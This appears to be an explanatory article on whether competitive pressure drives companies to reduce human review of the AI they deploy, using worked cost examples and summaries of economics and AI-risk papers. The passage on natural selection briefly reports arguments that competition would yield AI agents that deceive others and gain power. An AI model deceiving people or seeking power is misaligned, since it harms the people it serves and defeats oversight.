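# Competitive pressure on companies to cut human review of the AI they use

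## Human review of deployed AI and how a company decides how much to do

Human review of AI means that a person checks what an AI system produces or does, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change or stop it. Insurers, banks, hospitals, law firms, shops and software businesses must decide how much checking to pay for. Reviewers cost money and slow work down, but an AI system that nobody checks will eventually make a mistake. Whether competition pushes companies to check less than they should is disputed, and the answer depends on markets, insurance and law at least as much as on the technology.

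The deployer, the company that uses an AI system in its own business, decides how much human review to do. It is usually not the developer that built the system. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, draws a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It defines a "deployer" as whoever uses one "under its authority" for anything other than private purposes. An insurer that licenses a language model to sort claims is a deployer. A bank that trains its own credit-scoring model and uses the scores to make lending decisions is both developer and deployer. The developer has most of the influence over how often the system errs, while the deployer decides which tasks to give it, what it may access or change, and whether anyone checks the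 result.

Many companies now deploy AI. In December 2026, Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25.0% of US establishments use AI, a figure that Goldman Sachs economists took from the Census Bureau's regular business survey. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share was 40.7%, averaged over the six survey rounds to early October, according to a chart of the Bureau's data in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). In the European Union, the share of businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the European Data Portal. The American survey defines use broadly, asking about AI in any business function over the past two weeks, so a firm that edits emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that lets software settle claims.

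The second sort of firm is the one that matters for review, and it is no longer unusual. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) report that organisations already use AI agents to process documents, answer customers' queries and write code that goes into live products. An agent is a system that works through a task in several steps, acting and then observing the result, so it can make mistakes in what it does as well as in what it writes.

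### Forms of review

Everything a deployer does to watch and correct its AI makes up its oversight: human review, but also automated checks, limits on access, logs and audits. Regulators often write "human oversight" for something close to what is here called human review. The EDPS, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), for instance, uses it for a person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. (The EDPS is the European Data Protection Supervisor, which watches over the EU institutions' own handling of personal data.)

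The most demanding form of review requires a person to approve every action before the AI takes it. For example, a law firm's software drafts letters to the other side, and a solicitor reads each one before it goes out. With agents, a company can build this approval step into the software. Reid and colleagues describe approval checkpoints in the program surrounding the model that determine how much the agent may do on its own. The EDPS considers review at this stage potentially the most consequential kind, because the reviewer can still step in before the action affects anyone.

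Many companies will want approval only above some threshold. A retailer might let its customer-service agent pay refunds of up to $100 and send anything larger to a supervisor. The threshold need not be an amount of money. It can also be the system's own stated confidence, so that the company accepts the answers the AI is sure of and a person looks at the rest. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a study from the company Scale AI, work out what such a rule delivers:

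reliability = (share accepted × success rate of accepted cases) + (share reviewed × success rate of reviewed cases)

Chatrath and colleagues tested the method on 750 audits of patient records, with 16 AI systems and a target of 76% reliability. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but reaching the target required human review of 39.2% of the first system's cases and only 29.6% of the second's. The paper attributes such gaps to how well the available signal, here the agent's confidence, identifies the cases where the agent is likely to be wrong. Both review rates are high for a gain of about three and a half points, partly because the method requires a cautious statistical lower bound, not just the average, to reach the target. The test also assumed that human reviewers would succeed, rather than measuring whether they did. Even so, the results suggest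 that a deployer can't determine the right amount of review from an accuracy score alone.

Sampling involves even less human review. A bank's compliance staff might read 50 of the 1,000 conversations its chatbot had last week. If they catch 60% of the errors in those conversations, they find only 3% of all the errors, so sampling directly fixes very little. It does give the bank an estimate of how often the chatbot goes wrong and a chance to fix recurring errors.

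Under review on complaint, a person checks the AI's decision only after a customer objects. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of an insurer that infers from drivers' social media posts whether they are safe, and sets their premiums accordingly with no real human involvement. Having a person review the price whenever a driver disputes it would cost the insurer little, since most drivers never will. But the ICO notes in *What is ADM?* (2026) that profiling is often invisible to the people it affects, and a driver who doesn't know that the insurer read their posts cannot complain that it did.

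Finally, a company can rely on automated checks alone. For example, a software business might let an AI-written change go live once it passes the tests, without an engineer reading it. This is oversight, but not human review. How sensible it is depends heavily on the work. Reid and colleagues argue that software is unusual because a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner's judgement. So a practice that suits a software business could be reckless in a law firm, even if both use the same model.

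Most sizable deployers will use several of these at once. Less review is not in itself a failing. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) asks for oversight in proportion to risk and accepts lighter approaches where the risk is lower.

### Cutting review and letting it become nominal

A company can cut review openly. For example, it might stop reviewing refunds under $100, move the staff to other work and record the savings. It can also let review become nominal, meaning that a reviewer is still assigned but lacks the time, information or authority to change the result.

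For *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO looked at employers that use software to score job applicants. The evidence these employers supplied indicated that the tools were making the decisions in practice, although most of the employers believed the software only supported decisions that people made. In the ICO's illustration, a hiring manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score, and has been trained to review every candidate. The manager reads the green ones, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as fully automated, even though the manager clicked on each one. Its test is whether somebody with the authority, discretion and competence to alter the decision can exercise real influence over it before it takes effect.

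That manager lacked time, or at least the habit of spending it on weak candidates. Other reviewers may lack authority. The EDPS cites the algorithm that the exams regulator Ofqual used in 2020 to standardise British school grades, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm worked on anyone's grades. Even a reviewer with plenty of time and full authority may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

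When a company openly cuts human review, its managers know what risk they have taken on, and an insurer or a regulator can ask about it. British law lets employers either involve a person properly in each decision or automate it and apply a set of legal safeguards for the people affected. A company whose review is only nominal may do neither, quite possibly without knowing, and outsiders can't easily tell which companies those are. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites survey data in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they check its outputs, and the hiring manager's employer could honestly have said the same.

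### The decision rule

How much review should a company do, looking only to its own interest? For a single case it needs four quantities. The error rate is how often the AI gets such a case wrong. The detection rate is the share of those errors that a reviewer catches. Then there is the loss the company bears when an error gets through, which takes in refunds, lost customers, damages and fines, and there is the cost of the review itself, including any delay. The company gains from reviewing the case when

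error rate × detection rate × loss the company bears > cost of the review.

That leaves out everyone else. The external loss is the part of the harm from an error that falls on people other than the deployer and that it does not have to pay for, such as the wages an applicant misses after a mistaken rejection. Society as a whole gains from the review when

error rate × detection rate × (loss the company bears + external loss) > cost of the review.

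In an invented example, an AI system gets 2% of cases wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors at a cost of $4 per case. Each missed error costs the company $200 and other people $600. Review would save the company an average of $2.40 per case, which is less than the $4 it costs, even though the total saving, including other people's, would be $9.60.

| Per case | Company | Other people | Everyone |
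|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss that review prevents | $2.40 | $7.20 | $9.60 |
| Cost of review | $4.00 | $0 | $4.00 |
| Net result of reviewing | −$1.60 | +$7.20 | +$5.60 |

The company gains $2.40 from a review that costs it $4, so it skips the review and is $1.60 better off per case. Society would have gained $9.60 for the same $4. Over 100,000 cases the company saves $160,000 by not looking. Of the 2,000 errors in those cases, 1,200 that a reviewer would have caught now go through, and they cost other people $720,000. (The other 800 would have slipped past the reviewer anyway.)

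With everything else fixed, the company starts reviewing once the AI's error rate passes about 3.3%, but review is worth its cost to society as a whole from about 0.8%. Between those two rates, the company would lose money by checking the AI, even though everyone together would be better off if somebody did. Below 0.8%, review costs more than it saves for both the company and society. Shifting more of the losses onto the company could also lead it to review. If a court or a regulator made it pay $134 of the $600 that now falls on others, a little over a fifth, reviewing would just pay for itself.

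Much the same rule applies to individual workers. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) mathematically models a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and then decide how hard to check the result. The worker's benefit from checking is, at its core, the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that checking reveals the error, times what the worker has at stake, minus the effort of checking. The model also includes the effort of redoing the task and the chance that the worker gets it wrong too. Because worker and employer have different amounts at stake in the model, a rational worker may skip checks that the employer would have wanted. The gap between company and society can therefore recur between worker and company.

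Huang and colleagues also find that a tiny difference in how good workers are at checking can separate one who verifies the AI's work from one who hands over the task and never looks. The simple rule gives a similar result when all cases are alike. In the example, a company would check every case if each review cost $2.30 and none if each cost $2.50. Thresholds make sense because real cases differ. A deployer can apply the rule case by case and send people only the claims that are large or doubtful enough to pass it.

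The rule simplifies in important ways. It assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss. This is about right when a reviewer approves a decision before it takes effect, but it overstates the benefit of review after a complaint, when some of the harm has already happened. The rule also ignores mistakes that reviewers introduce. Finally, it uses averages, and an average loss of $200 could mean $200 every time or $200,000 once in a thousand errors. A small company might go bankrupt before it could pay the larger loss.

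Nominal review is hard to justify under this rule. Suppose the reviewer in the example only glances at each case, at a cost of 50 cents, and catches 5% of the errors. The review saves the company only 20 cents per case, so under the rule the company should stop it. A company that continues anyway may not know how little the reviewer catches, or it may want something the rule leaves out, such as being able to tell a customer or a regulator that a person made the decision. The EDPS warns against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability in this way.

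Four views on competition and review disagree about the terms of this rule. People who think competition drives review below a safe level stress the external loss, which careless rivals don't bear either. They also count lost customers as a cost of review, on top of the reviewer's time, because review makes a company slower and more expensive. Those who think markets reward companies that check their AI believe the company's own loss is far larger than it first appears, because customers, business partners and insurers react to its errors. Those who think much human review is worth cutting argue that the error rate or the detection rate is often so low that review costs more than it saves, even when everyone's losses are counted. Others think review wears away inside companies even without rivals, because the detection rate falls as reviewers come to trust the machine and managers stop asking.

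## The view that competition drives review below a safe level

People who hold this view think that a company that checks its AI properly has higher costs and slower service than one that doesn't. They think the careful company must cut its review or shrink, because customers mostly can't tell the two apart. Review across the industry then drifts down towards the level at the least careful companies, even if deployers aren't unusually careless and every manager would rather keep more review. A "safe" level here is the one at which review is worth its cost, counting everyone's losses, including outsiders'.

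### Selection among companies

The argument entered the debate about AI in a broader form. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, including AI agents. He expects competition among corporations and militaries to produce agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the same reasoning to oversight, describing strong pressures to replace people with AI, give it more control and oversee it less. An essay in TIME argues that economic pressure to adopt the most effective systems gives people a reason to cede more and more power to them.

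Hendrycks mainly discusses selection among AI systems, but the argument also applies to the companies that use them. For it to hold, companies must differ in how much they review, and reviewing less must make a company grow faster. The differences must also last, because companies either keep their habits or copy faster-growing competitors. Nobody has to decide that review is worthless. If careful insurers lose customers to careless ones every year, the average claim gets less review even though no insurer has changed its policy.

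The argument depends mostly on the claim that less review means faster growth, which may not hold. A company that skips review pays for more errors, so whether it grows faster depends largely on how soon it bears those costs. The saving also has to be large enough to matter alongside everything else that makes one insurer cheaper than another. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticizes Hendrycks for offering verbal arguments when biology and economics have many formal models to draw on. Two papers from early 2026 now model parts of the argument, one covering checking, with competition discussed mostly in prose, and the other covering competition without checking.

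Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) had earlier applied the argument to individual companies in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage against companies that hand over substantial control, and possibly to become uncompetitive. Other pressures add to this. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train, so investors favour businesses that can grow without adding people. Employing people also involves taxes and labour rules that largely don't apply to software. Once a task looks likely to go to AI, companies and workers have little reason to invest in learning it, which would leave fewer people able to check the AI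 later.

Kulveit and colleagues think the economy serves people partly because it needs their work and judgement, so they see removing the reviewer as a loss even where the AI decides well. But they also expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions than people, which partly weakens the case that review is worth its cost, because a reviewer who is worse than the system won't catch many of its errors. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, applies this reasoning to company law. He argues that if tax software becomes better than human specialists, directors could probably fulfil their duties without having a person double-check it, much as nobody expects an accountant to redo a spreadsheet's sums by hand. The worry about errors therefore mostly concerns the period before then, when AI is cheap enough to use everywhere but still wrong often enough to matter.

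*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. The full disempowerment scenario does depend on that assumption, but the claim about deployers requires much less. Companies can undercut competitors with the AI systems they already have, so long as review costs a company more than it saves.

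### The cost of automating and the cost of verifying

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a reason to expect that review will stop paying for more and more work. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) In their model every task has two costs. The cost to automate is what a company pays to have AI do the task:

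cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

Computing power and knowledge both grow, so this cost falls for every task. The cost to verify is what the company pays to have a person establish whether the AI did the task properly:

cost to verify = checker's wage × time until an error shows ÷ checker's experience

An error can take milliseconds to show, as with code that won't compile, or years, as with a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues treat this delay as a cost because whoever signs off the work is responsible for it until the outcome is known. The cost doubles if the delay doubles, and halves if the checker has twice the experience. But if experienced people's pay rises faster than their efficiency, hiring more experienced checkers makes each check more expensive. The formula doesn't include computing power, which is why the cost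 changes slowly.

A company automates a task when automating it costs less than paying a person to do it. It can afford to verify the result when checking it costs less than the company's verification budget, the most it is willing to pay to have that task checked. These two conditions divide all work into four zones, shown here with an everyday example of each.

| Zone | Automating | Verifying | Illustration |
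|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Cheap | Affordable | Code that a good set of tests covers |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Cheap | Unaffordable | Contract terms that matter only in a dispute years later |
| Human Artisan Zone | Expensive | Affordable | Repairing an old boiler |
| Pure Tacit Zone | Expensive | Unaffordable | Deciding which country to expand into |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably verify. They acknowledge that this is a rough gauge, because the second share includes work that no AI does. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can affordably verify 50%, so the gap is 10 points. If only 35% of tasks meet both conditions, 25% of all tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where AI can do the work cheaply but people can't affordably verify it. The danger in the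 model comes from these tasks.

As AI gets cheaper, tasks move out of the bottom two rows of the table and into the top two. No equally reliable force moves them from the Runaway Risk Zone to the Safe Industrial Zone. Verification may even get more expensive, because people learn to check work by doing it, and AI takes over the routine work that juniors learn from. In the simplest version of the model, the long-run stock of experience is proportional to routine work plus simulated practice. If routine work halves and there is no simulated practice, experience eventually halves too, which doubles the cost of verifying everything. As early evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the mechanism, but the research measured employment, and it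 is still a guess that the next generation of checkers will be worse.

A company uses AI in the Runaway Risk Zone because it saves on wages and expects its own losses from errors to be smaller than the cost of checking. In the earlier worked example, the company's budget for checking a case was $2.40, too little for a $4 review. If the company had counted other people's losses, the budget would have been $9.60, and the case would have been in the Safe Industrial Zone even with the same technology. So the boundary between the two zones depends partly on who pays for errors.

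In the model's formal version, the company picks the verification budget that keeps the following total as low as possible:

spending on verification + (share of the harm the company pays for × harm from unverified work)

The company can bear a share of the harm through lawsuits, insurance premiums or damage to its reputation. As that share approaches zero, so does the company's reason to verify, and it cuts its verification budget to the bare minimum. This is what Catalini and colleagues mean when they call unverified deployment "privately rational".

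Strictly, Catalini and colleagues' result is about harm that companies don't pay for, and the number of competitors doesn't appear in it. They write of competitive pressure throughout, but they only sketch this part of the model and leave the full treatment to a later version. Their paper gives a good reason to think that review could become unprofitable for a growing range of work, but much less reason to think that rivals make the problem worse.

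The model also depends on checks remaining expensive. A deployer can lower the cost by sending people only the doubtful cases and by having a second AI check the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that similar systems share blind spots, so the same error may get past both. Their model includes a large penalty for this, but they assume the penalty rather than measure it. If automated checks catch most of what a person would, the Runaway Risk Zone will be much smaller than they fear, and companies could safely cut human review a long way.

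### Undercutting a careful rival

Adding rivals to the worked example illustrates the part of the argument that is made mostly in words rather than in the model. Suppose the company sells claims handling to small insurers and has other costs of $14.40 per case.

| Cost per case | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Other running costs | $14.40 | $14.40 |
| Review | $4.00 | $0 |
| Company's expected loss from missed errors | $1.60 | $4.00 |
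| **Company's total** | **$20.00** | **$18.40** |
| Expected external loss | $4.80 | $12.00 |
| **Everyone's total** | **$24.80** | **$30.40** |

At first, several companies review every case, charge $20.50 and make 50 cents per case. Then one of them stops reviewing and cuts its price to $19.50. It now makes $1.10 per case and attracts new customers. A rival that keeps reviewing can either hold its price and lose business or match the new price and lose 50 cents per case. It could also stop reviewing. Once several companies have done so, they undercut each other until the price is close to $18.40. At that price, a company that still reviews loses about $1.60 per case, or $160,000 a year on 100,000 cases.

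By then nearly all of the saving has gone to customers, and the companies earn no more than they did at the start. The people harmed by errors are worse off by $7.20 per case. Because the price is lower, customers will probably send in more cases, which adds to the total harm. No company has been reckless by its own standards, and one that went back to reviewing would lose money.

The careful company could try charging $20.50 and advertising its review. That works if customers can verify the claim and care about it. People who trust markets to reward careful companies believe customers often do both. Catalini and colleagues instead expect a "lemons market", named after the used-car market, where buyers can't spot the bad cars and so won't pay extra for good ones. Nominal review makes the problem worse. A reviewer who glances at each case costs 50 cents and saves the company 20 cents, which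 brings the company's costs to $18.70. The company can truthfully tell customers that a person looks at every case and still undercut the careful company by more than a dollar.

The example depends on the size of the saving. Skipping review cuts the company's costs by 8%, which many customers would notice. If it cut them by half a percent, ordinary differences in rents and wages would be much larger than the saving, and the careful company could probably carry on.

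### What competition adds to the external loss

A serious objection is that a company with no rivals would skip the review too, because a monopolist would save the same $1.60 per case and keep it as profit. The company in the example skips review because it doesn't pay the $600 that each missed error costs other people, whether it has ten competitors or none. If companies did have to pay for those errors, the one that reviews would have costs of $24.80 and the one that doesn't would have costs of $30.40, so competition would drive out the company that skips review. On this view, competition only passes on the costs companies face, and it is a mistake to blame it for too little review.

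The objection is right about this example. The external loss leads the company to cut review, and the rivals only affect who gets the $1.60. Defending the claim that competition itself lowers review requires showing that rivals change the company's decision. They can do so in several ways, some more convincing than others.

The simplest argument for this view is that competition removes the profit a company could spend on extra review. A monopolist that charges $25 makes $5 per case with review and $6.60 without. If its managers care about the people whom errors harm, or just dislike scandals, they can keep the review and shareholders will still do well. A company selling at $18.40 can't do this, because it would lose $1.60 on each case with review. But this only matters if some companies would otherwise do more review than is most profitable, and many monopolists would drop review to make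 the $6.60.

Thin margins also give a company less reason to guard against a large loss. Suppose the company's own loss averages $400 per missed error instead of $200, but arrives as one claim of $400,000 for every thousand errors. Review then saves the company an average of $4.80 per case, so it is worth the $4. But a company with only $200,000 can't lose more than that, so its owners lose an average of only $200 per missed error. Review saves them $2.40 per case, and they do better to skip it and risk bankruptcy. Years of price cutting would leave more companies in that position.

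Shorter horizons have a similar effect. If the $400 falls due after three years and the company has a one-in-five chance of failing each year, it has only about a 51% chance of surviving to pay. Its expected loss is about $205, so review again isn't worth it. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, errors that take years to surface also cost the most to verify, so both problems affect the same kind of work.

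Competition on speed makes review more expensive. People who want a loan may take the first offer that arrives, so a bank that spends an afternoon checking the AI's decision may lose the customer if it has rivals. The applicant might hardly mind the wait, but the bank loses its whole profit on the loan. Most of that profit goes to another bank, so review costs the bank more than it costs society, and the bank may do too little of it. This is probably the best answer to the objection, because it applies even if the bank's errors harm nobody else.

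Pressure from investors is harder to attribute to competition, because a monopolist's shareholders also like higher profits. But a company in a growing market often has to raise money to keep up with its rivals. Investors can compare the companies' costs per case, while undetected errors don't appear in their accounts. If capital goes to businesses that can grow without adding people, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, a company that hires a reviewer for every few thousand cases will struggle to raise money.

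Finally, some losses fall on the industry as a whole. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) prove that such losses can make competing firms automate too much. Their model is about jobs and includes no reviewers or errors, so it applies to review only by analogy.

In the model, a number of identical firms each decide what share of their tasks to hand to AI. Each automated task saves the difference between the worker's wage and the cost of the AI, though tasks get harder to integrate as the share rises. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the industry. With N firms, the one that laid off the workers keeps the entire saving and bears only 1/N of the lost sales. Every firm therefore automates more than would maximise the firms' combined profits. When neither the actual nor the ideal level is at zero or 100%, the difference is

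excess automation = (sales lost per automated task ÷ difficulty of integration) × (1 − 1/N)

A monopolist does not automate too much, because all the lost sales are its own. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30% as much as a worker, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay. With those values and the integration difficulty used in the paper's charts, the firms as a group would do best by automating 35% of tasks. Two competing firms would automate 52.5%, seven would automate 65%, and a very large number would approach 70%, twice the ideal. The excess is largest in fragmented industries because each firm there bears the smallest share of the lost sales it causes.

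Automating too much leaves both workers and owners worse off, but foreseeing this doesn't stop firms, because automating that much is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. If five firms out of ten agree to hold back, those five still automate more than the ideal, and each would gain by breaking the agreement.

The equivalent for review would be an error that puts customers off a whole trade. Suppose each missed error in the claims example also costs the industry $300 in lost profit, split equally among its firms. A monopolist then loses $500 per missed error, so review saves it $6 per case and it reviews. With two firms, each loses $350 per missed error of its own and saves $4.20 per case by reviewing, which is still just enough to justify review. With three, each loses $300 and saves $3.60, which is too little, so they stop reviewing.

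So the number of rivals can affect whether review is profitable, but only through losses that fall inside the industry. When the AI wrongly refuses a patient's claim, the patient's loss falls outside the industry, and a monopolist has no more reason to count it than any other company has. The number of rivals also affects how much a company gains from what it learns by checking. Catalini and colleagues point out that one deployer's verification work produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other deployers can use. A monopolist would keep most of that benefit, while one firm among fifty would give most of it away. Neither paper estimates how much of the harm or benefit is shared across the industry in this way, and the shared part may be quite small for ordinary decisions about claims or loans.

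### Evidence that would count against the view

If the external loss is enough to explain thin review, dominant companies should review as little as companies in crowded markets that do the same kind of work with the same legal exposure. Finding this would be strong evidence against the view, as would finding that review stays the same when new rivals enter a market or a price war begins.

Prices and profits can help separate the explanations. In the claims example, customers get the $1.60 because of competition, and the companies end up no richer. If companies that cut review keep their prices the same and report higher margins for years, they weren't forced to cut it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a related test of their own model, checking whether profits fall while firms lay off large numbers of workers. They say displacement hasn't yet reached the scale and speed the test requires.

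A manager's statement that competitors left the company no choice is weaker evidence than either of these, because a manager who only wanted to save money could say the same. The statement would be stronger evidence if the company had cut its review only after a cheaper rival took some of its customers.

If the selection argument is right, companies that review less should gain market share from similar companies that review more. If they don't, or if review is a trivial part of what most deployers spend, competition does little to favor companies that cut it. The argument that the problem will get worse depends on verification staying expensive while automation gets cheaper. If the cost of a reliable check, whether by a person or a machine, fell as fast as the cost of the work, the incentive to skip the check would shrink even in the most competitive markets.

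## The view that markets reward companies that check their AI

In the claims example, a company dropped review, cut its price and took customers from its careful rivals. People who think markets protect review doubt that customers would switch so readily. A small insurer that outsources its claims still has to answer complaints and could lose money on errors, so it would probably ask why the price was so low, and it would leave if the mistakes piled up. On this view, competition protects review because a company that skips it saves a few dollars per case but risks losing years of profit when unhappy customers move to a rival.

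### How a reputation pays for quality

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest. In their model, the seller has no other reason to be honest, because no court enforces its promises and its managers put no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers can't tell before paying whether a product is better than a basic level of quality, but they know who sold it and they talk to each other. If a seller cheats one buyer, all buyers know by the next period and never trust its promises again.

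Suppose competition has pushed the price of good quality down to what it costs to produce. An honest seller then makes no profit. A seller that sells the basic version at the good version's price makes a profit once and loses only future sales that would have earned it no profit, so every seller would cheat. Buyers foresee this and will pay only for basic quality, so they aren't deceived, but they can't buy the good version.

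A higher price solves the problem if it is far enough above cost that the profit an honest seller earns over time is worth more than the gain from cheating once. Klein and Leffler liken this premium to "protection money" that buyers pay. Such profits would normally attract new sellers who charge less, but buyers in the model take a low price as a sign of basic quality, because they know a seller with a thin margin has little to lose by cheating. New sellers instead compete by spending money on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as advertising or an expensive sign, until the extra profit is gone.

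In Klein and Leffler's model, customers in the claims example who wanted reviewed work would see the careless company's $19.50 price as too low to trust. The model and the price war account differ on how customers interpret a low price, which probably varies a lot between a procurement department and someone looking for cheap car insurance.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also concludes that good quality must sell for more than it costs. An earlier version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives the size of the premium:

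premium = interest rate per period × (cost of good quality − cost of basic quality)

The claims company's total cost is $20.00 per case with review and $18.40 without. At an interest rate of 10% per period, the premium is 16 cents, so the price is $20.16. If the company secretly stops reviewing, it makes $1.76 on a case before its customers leave. If it keeps reviewing, it makes 16 cents now and in every later period, which is also worth $1.76 today. At any lower price, cheating would be worth more than reviewing, while a higher price would attract new companies. A newcomer has no reputation, so at first it has to sell reviewed work at the unreviewed price of $18.40 and lose $1.60. The 16 cents it earns in each later period just cover that loss.

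The sixteen-cent figure depends on the model's assumption that customers always find out within one period when a company stops reviewing. Shapiro shows that rare purchases, slow detection and qualities that are hard to observe even after purchase all act like a higher interest rate. If customers have only a 5% chance per period of noticing that review has stopped, the premium must be 20 times as large, or $3.20. That is twice the $1.60 that review adds to the company's costs, and many customers would rather risk unreviewed work than pay it. A minimum quality standard lowers the premium because it limits how far a cheating company can cut quality.

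### The chance of discovery

For a company deciding whether to keep its reviewers, the models come down to one condition. It keeps reviewing if

saving from skipping review ≤ chance of discovery × future profit it would lose

Say that review costs $4 per case, and that a customer sends one case per period and brings in $10 of profit each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar of profit next period is worth 90 cents today, a dollar the period after is worth 81 cents, and so on. The customer's future business is then worth $90. A 4.4% chance of discovery is enough to make the company review, since 4.4% of $90 is about $4. If the profit is only $2 per period, future business is worth $18 and the chance has to be 22%. (Review also prevents $2.40 of direct losses. Subtracting those from the saving lowers the two thresholds to 1.8% and 8.9%.)

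A customer acting alone may not reach even the lowest of these. In the example, skipping review adds an error in only 1.2% of cases, so a customer with one case per period will usually see nothing unusual. If 100 such customers share their experiences, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them has had an extra error. If that error makes all of them leave, the company will review even at the thin margin.

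Even with review, 0.8% of cases go wrong, so 100 customers of a careful company will more often than not include someone with a complaint. One bad experience is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and customers need to know the error rate. A large insurer that sends thousands of cases a year can measure it, but a private customer can't and may not need to. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, models buyers who judge quality imperfectly even after using the product, and finds that better firms still end up with more customers because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied. A careless company can therefore lose business gradually even if nobody proves that it stopped checking.

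### Competition and the profit at stake

More competition makes it easier for customers to leave, which strengthens the threat, but it also reduces the profit the company would lose. Here are three invented markets, each with a $4 saving and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Market | Profit per customer per period | Value of future profit | Customers who leave on discovery | Chance of discovery needed |
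|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant company | $10 | $90 | 10% | 44% |
| A few solid rivals | $5 | $45 | 80% | 11% |
| Many rivals, thin margins | $2 | $18 | 100% | 22% |

Review is safest in the middle row. Different numbers would move the best point, but the argument fails at both extremes, because a monopolist's customers can't punish it by switching to a rival, and a company that makes no profit has none to lose. *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (Rasmusen, 2012) builds on Klein and Leffler's model and finds that a firm with a monopoly on one product may be able to credibly promise quality in another at a lower price than competitive firms can. This counts against the view that more rivals always means more care.

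The company's prospects also matter. If it has a one-in-five chance of failing each period, the discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.72, future profit at the $10 margin falls from $90 to about $26, and the chance of discovery has to be nearly 16%. By contrast, Klein and Leffler note that firms expecting demand to grow need a smaller premium to stay honest, because they have more future business to protect. A start-up selling AI services could be both growing quickly and quite likely to fail.

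### Which errors customers can punish

Customers can punish a company for an error only if they can see the error, can trace it to the company, and would otherwise buy again. Uses of AI differ greatly on all three conditions.

| Use of AI | Do errors show? | Can people trace them to the company? | Would the person harmed buy again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's customer chatbot | Often at once, unless a wrong answer sounds right | Yes | Usually |
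| Software written for business clients | Usually when it fails | Usually | Yes, if the contract is up for renewal |
| Claims handling for an insurer | Overpayments in an audit, wrongful refusals mostly on complaint | Partly, since claimants may know only the insurer | The insurer would, but the claimant didn't choose the service |
| Drafting wills | Perhaps decades later | Yes | Rarely |
| Hidden screening of job applicants | Hardly ever | Rarely | No, applicants aren't customers |

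A shop's chatbot is the best case for this view. A shopper who gets a wrong answer about a refund knows which shop gave it and can post a screenshot right away. Job applicants, by contrast, are used to rejection and can't tell whether software misread their applications. They also pay the employer nothing, so they have no business to take elsewhere. The employer loses too when the software rejects a good candidate, but it never learns how that person would have performed. Because the chance of discovery is near zero, concern for its reputation wouldn't make the employer review the software's decisions at any realistic profit margin.

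Share prices fit this pattern, at least for failures that investors hear about. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' market value. Smaller firms lost more, and the reaction was stronger in recent years. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. Fairness may come last because unfair treatment often falls on people whose business the company doesn't need, while inaccurate answers mostly annoy paying customers.

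*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies that built or deployed the systems, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Companies that had only built the system had already warned investors about that type of risk in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that had only deployed it. The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The incidents come from databases that rely on press reports, so errors that nobody noticed are missing.

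Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a hopeful precedent from American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. Passengers, staff and insurers likewise have good reason to penalise a dangerous airline. But Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, points out that an airline may invest too little in safety if it knows more about its own risks than they do. Unless it has avoided finding out, a company that uses AI nearly always knows more about that AI than its customers do.

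### What business buyers can demand

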